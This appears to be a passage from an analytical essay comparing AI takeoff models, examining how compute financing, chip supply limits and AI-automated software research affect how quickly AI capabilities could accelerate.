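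*GATE* provides less evidence on this question. Epoch AI reports that even with modest returns to chip and software research, the model's economy gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. That result tests research returns while leaving the planner's spending unrestricted. Potlogea and Ho also tested changes that make the planner spend less, including the one that cut initial AI investment from 24% of output to 15%. If that cut applied equally to chips, the number bought in the first year would fall by only about 11%, because *GATE*'s purchase costs rise steeply with the number bought. At an a of 4, this would delay scale-up by a month.

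The August 2026 update of the AI Futures Model, which follows a trend rule, made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower by including the time a laboratory needs to train a new model after improving its algorithms. Halstead noted that the model still leaves out any unprecedented speed-up in chip production during takeoff, and he thought including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. These changes show the direction of compute supply's effect on takeoff, but not how much a different financing rule would change the pace.

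Studies of slower compute growth give a rough idea of that size. In Epoch AI's forecast, longer lead times delay OpenAI's trillion-dollar stock of compute, otherwise due around 2030, by about five years. But chips and algorithms keep improving during the delay, so if effective compute per dollar still rises 4x a year, OpenAI reaches its original 2030 level of effective compute only about a year late.

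The delay would be longer if a compute shortage also slowed the discovery of better algorithms, which Epoch AI expects to some extent. Its analysis also treats training compute separately from total compute. Laboratories could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. With OpenAI's total compute growing 2.2x a year in dollars, or about 2.9x in computation, training's share would have to rise about threefold in two years to sustain that pace. A laboratory that started at 20% would reach 60% and couldn't triple its share again.

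### When better software matters more than money

The financing rule matters less as *a* rises, and AI that does research is the most likely cause of a large rise. In the simple version of Davidson's model, once AI does about 25% of cognitive tasks, automation contributes more than growing human investment to growth in software and chip research. The threshold for spending on chips is higher, about 45%, because factories also need physical equipment. Both figures assume that the remaining human tasks don't hold AI back much, so the real thresholds are probably higher.

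Once AI does all software research, progress could speed up even with a fixed number of chips. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Davidson puts r at 1.25. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers need a year to double cumulative research. Their software is then 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,400 of them. The next doubling takes twice as much work but only about ten months. If r were 0.8, the chips could run only 1,700, and the next doubling would take 14 months. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, at least until software approaches its physical limits.

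Extra money saves very little time in such a period. In one of Davidson's examples, doubling software efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years, and a laboratory can run 100 million AI researchers. The doubling would then take about two weeks, though he rounds it to a month. A laboratory that could pay for four times the compute could finish in about four days, or 11 days sooner.

That calculation, like Davidson's simulations, leaves out the need for experiments, which could make money for chips matter again. Before AI can do most of the research, a is closer to 4, and a fourfold budget could still start the faster period months earlier.
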